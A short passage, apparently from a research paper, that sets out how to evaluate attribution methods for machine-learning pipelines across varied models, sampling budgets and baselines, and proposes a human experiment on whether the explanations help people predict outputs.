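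The choice of pipelines to test matters as much as the choice of data. A test that used only one trained network could miss known weaknesses of stage-by-stage attribution, such as its trouble with learned features whose changes nearly cancel. Tests should include several networks and tree ensembles trained from different random starts, along with pairs of pipelines that compute the same function in different ways. Sampling methods should run with suitable settings at several sampling budgets, and all methods should use the same baselines. The results should report errors in the size, sign and ranking of attributions, alongside the variation between repeated runs.

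Testing whether the explanations help people requires a separate experiment. One could show people an explanation of a prediction, ask them what the pipeline would output if a particular part of the image or record changed, and then run the pipeline on the changed input to check their answers.
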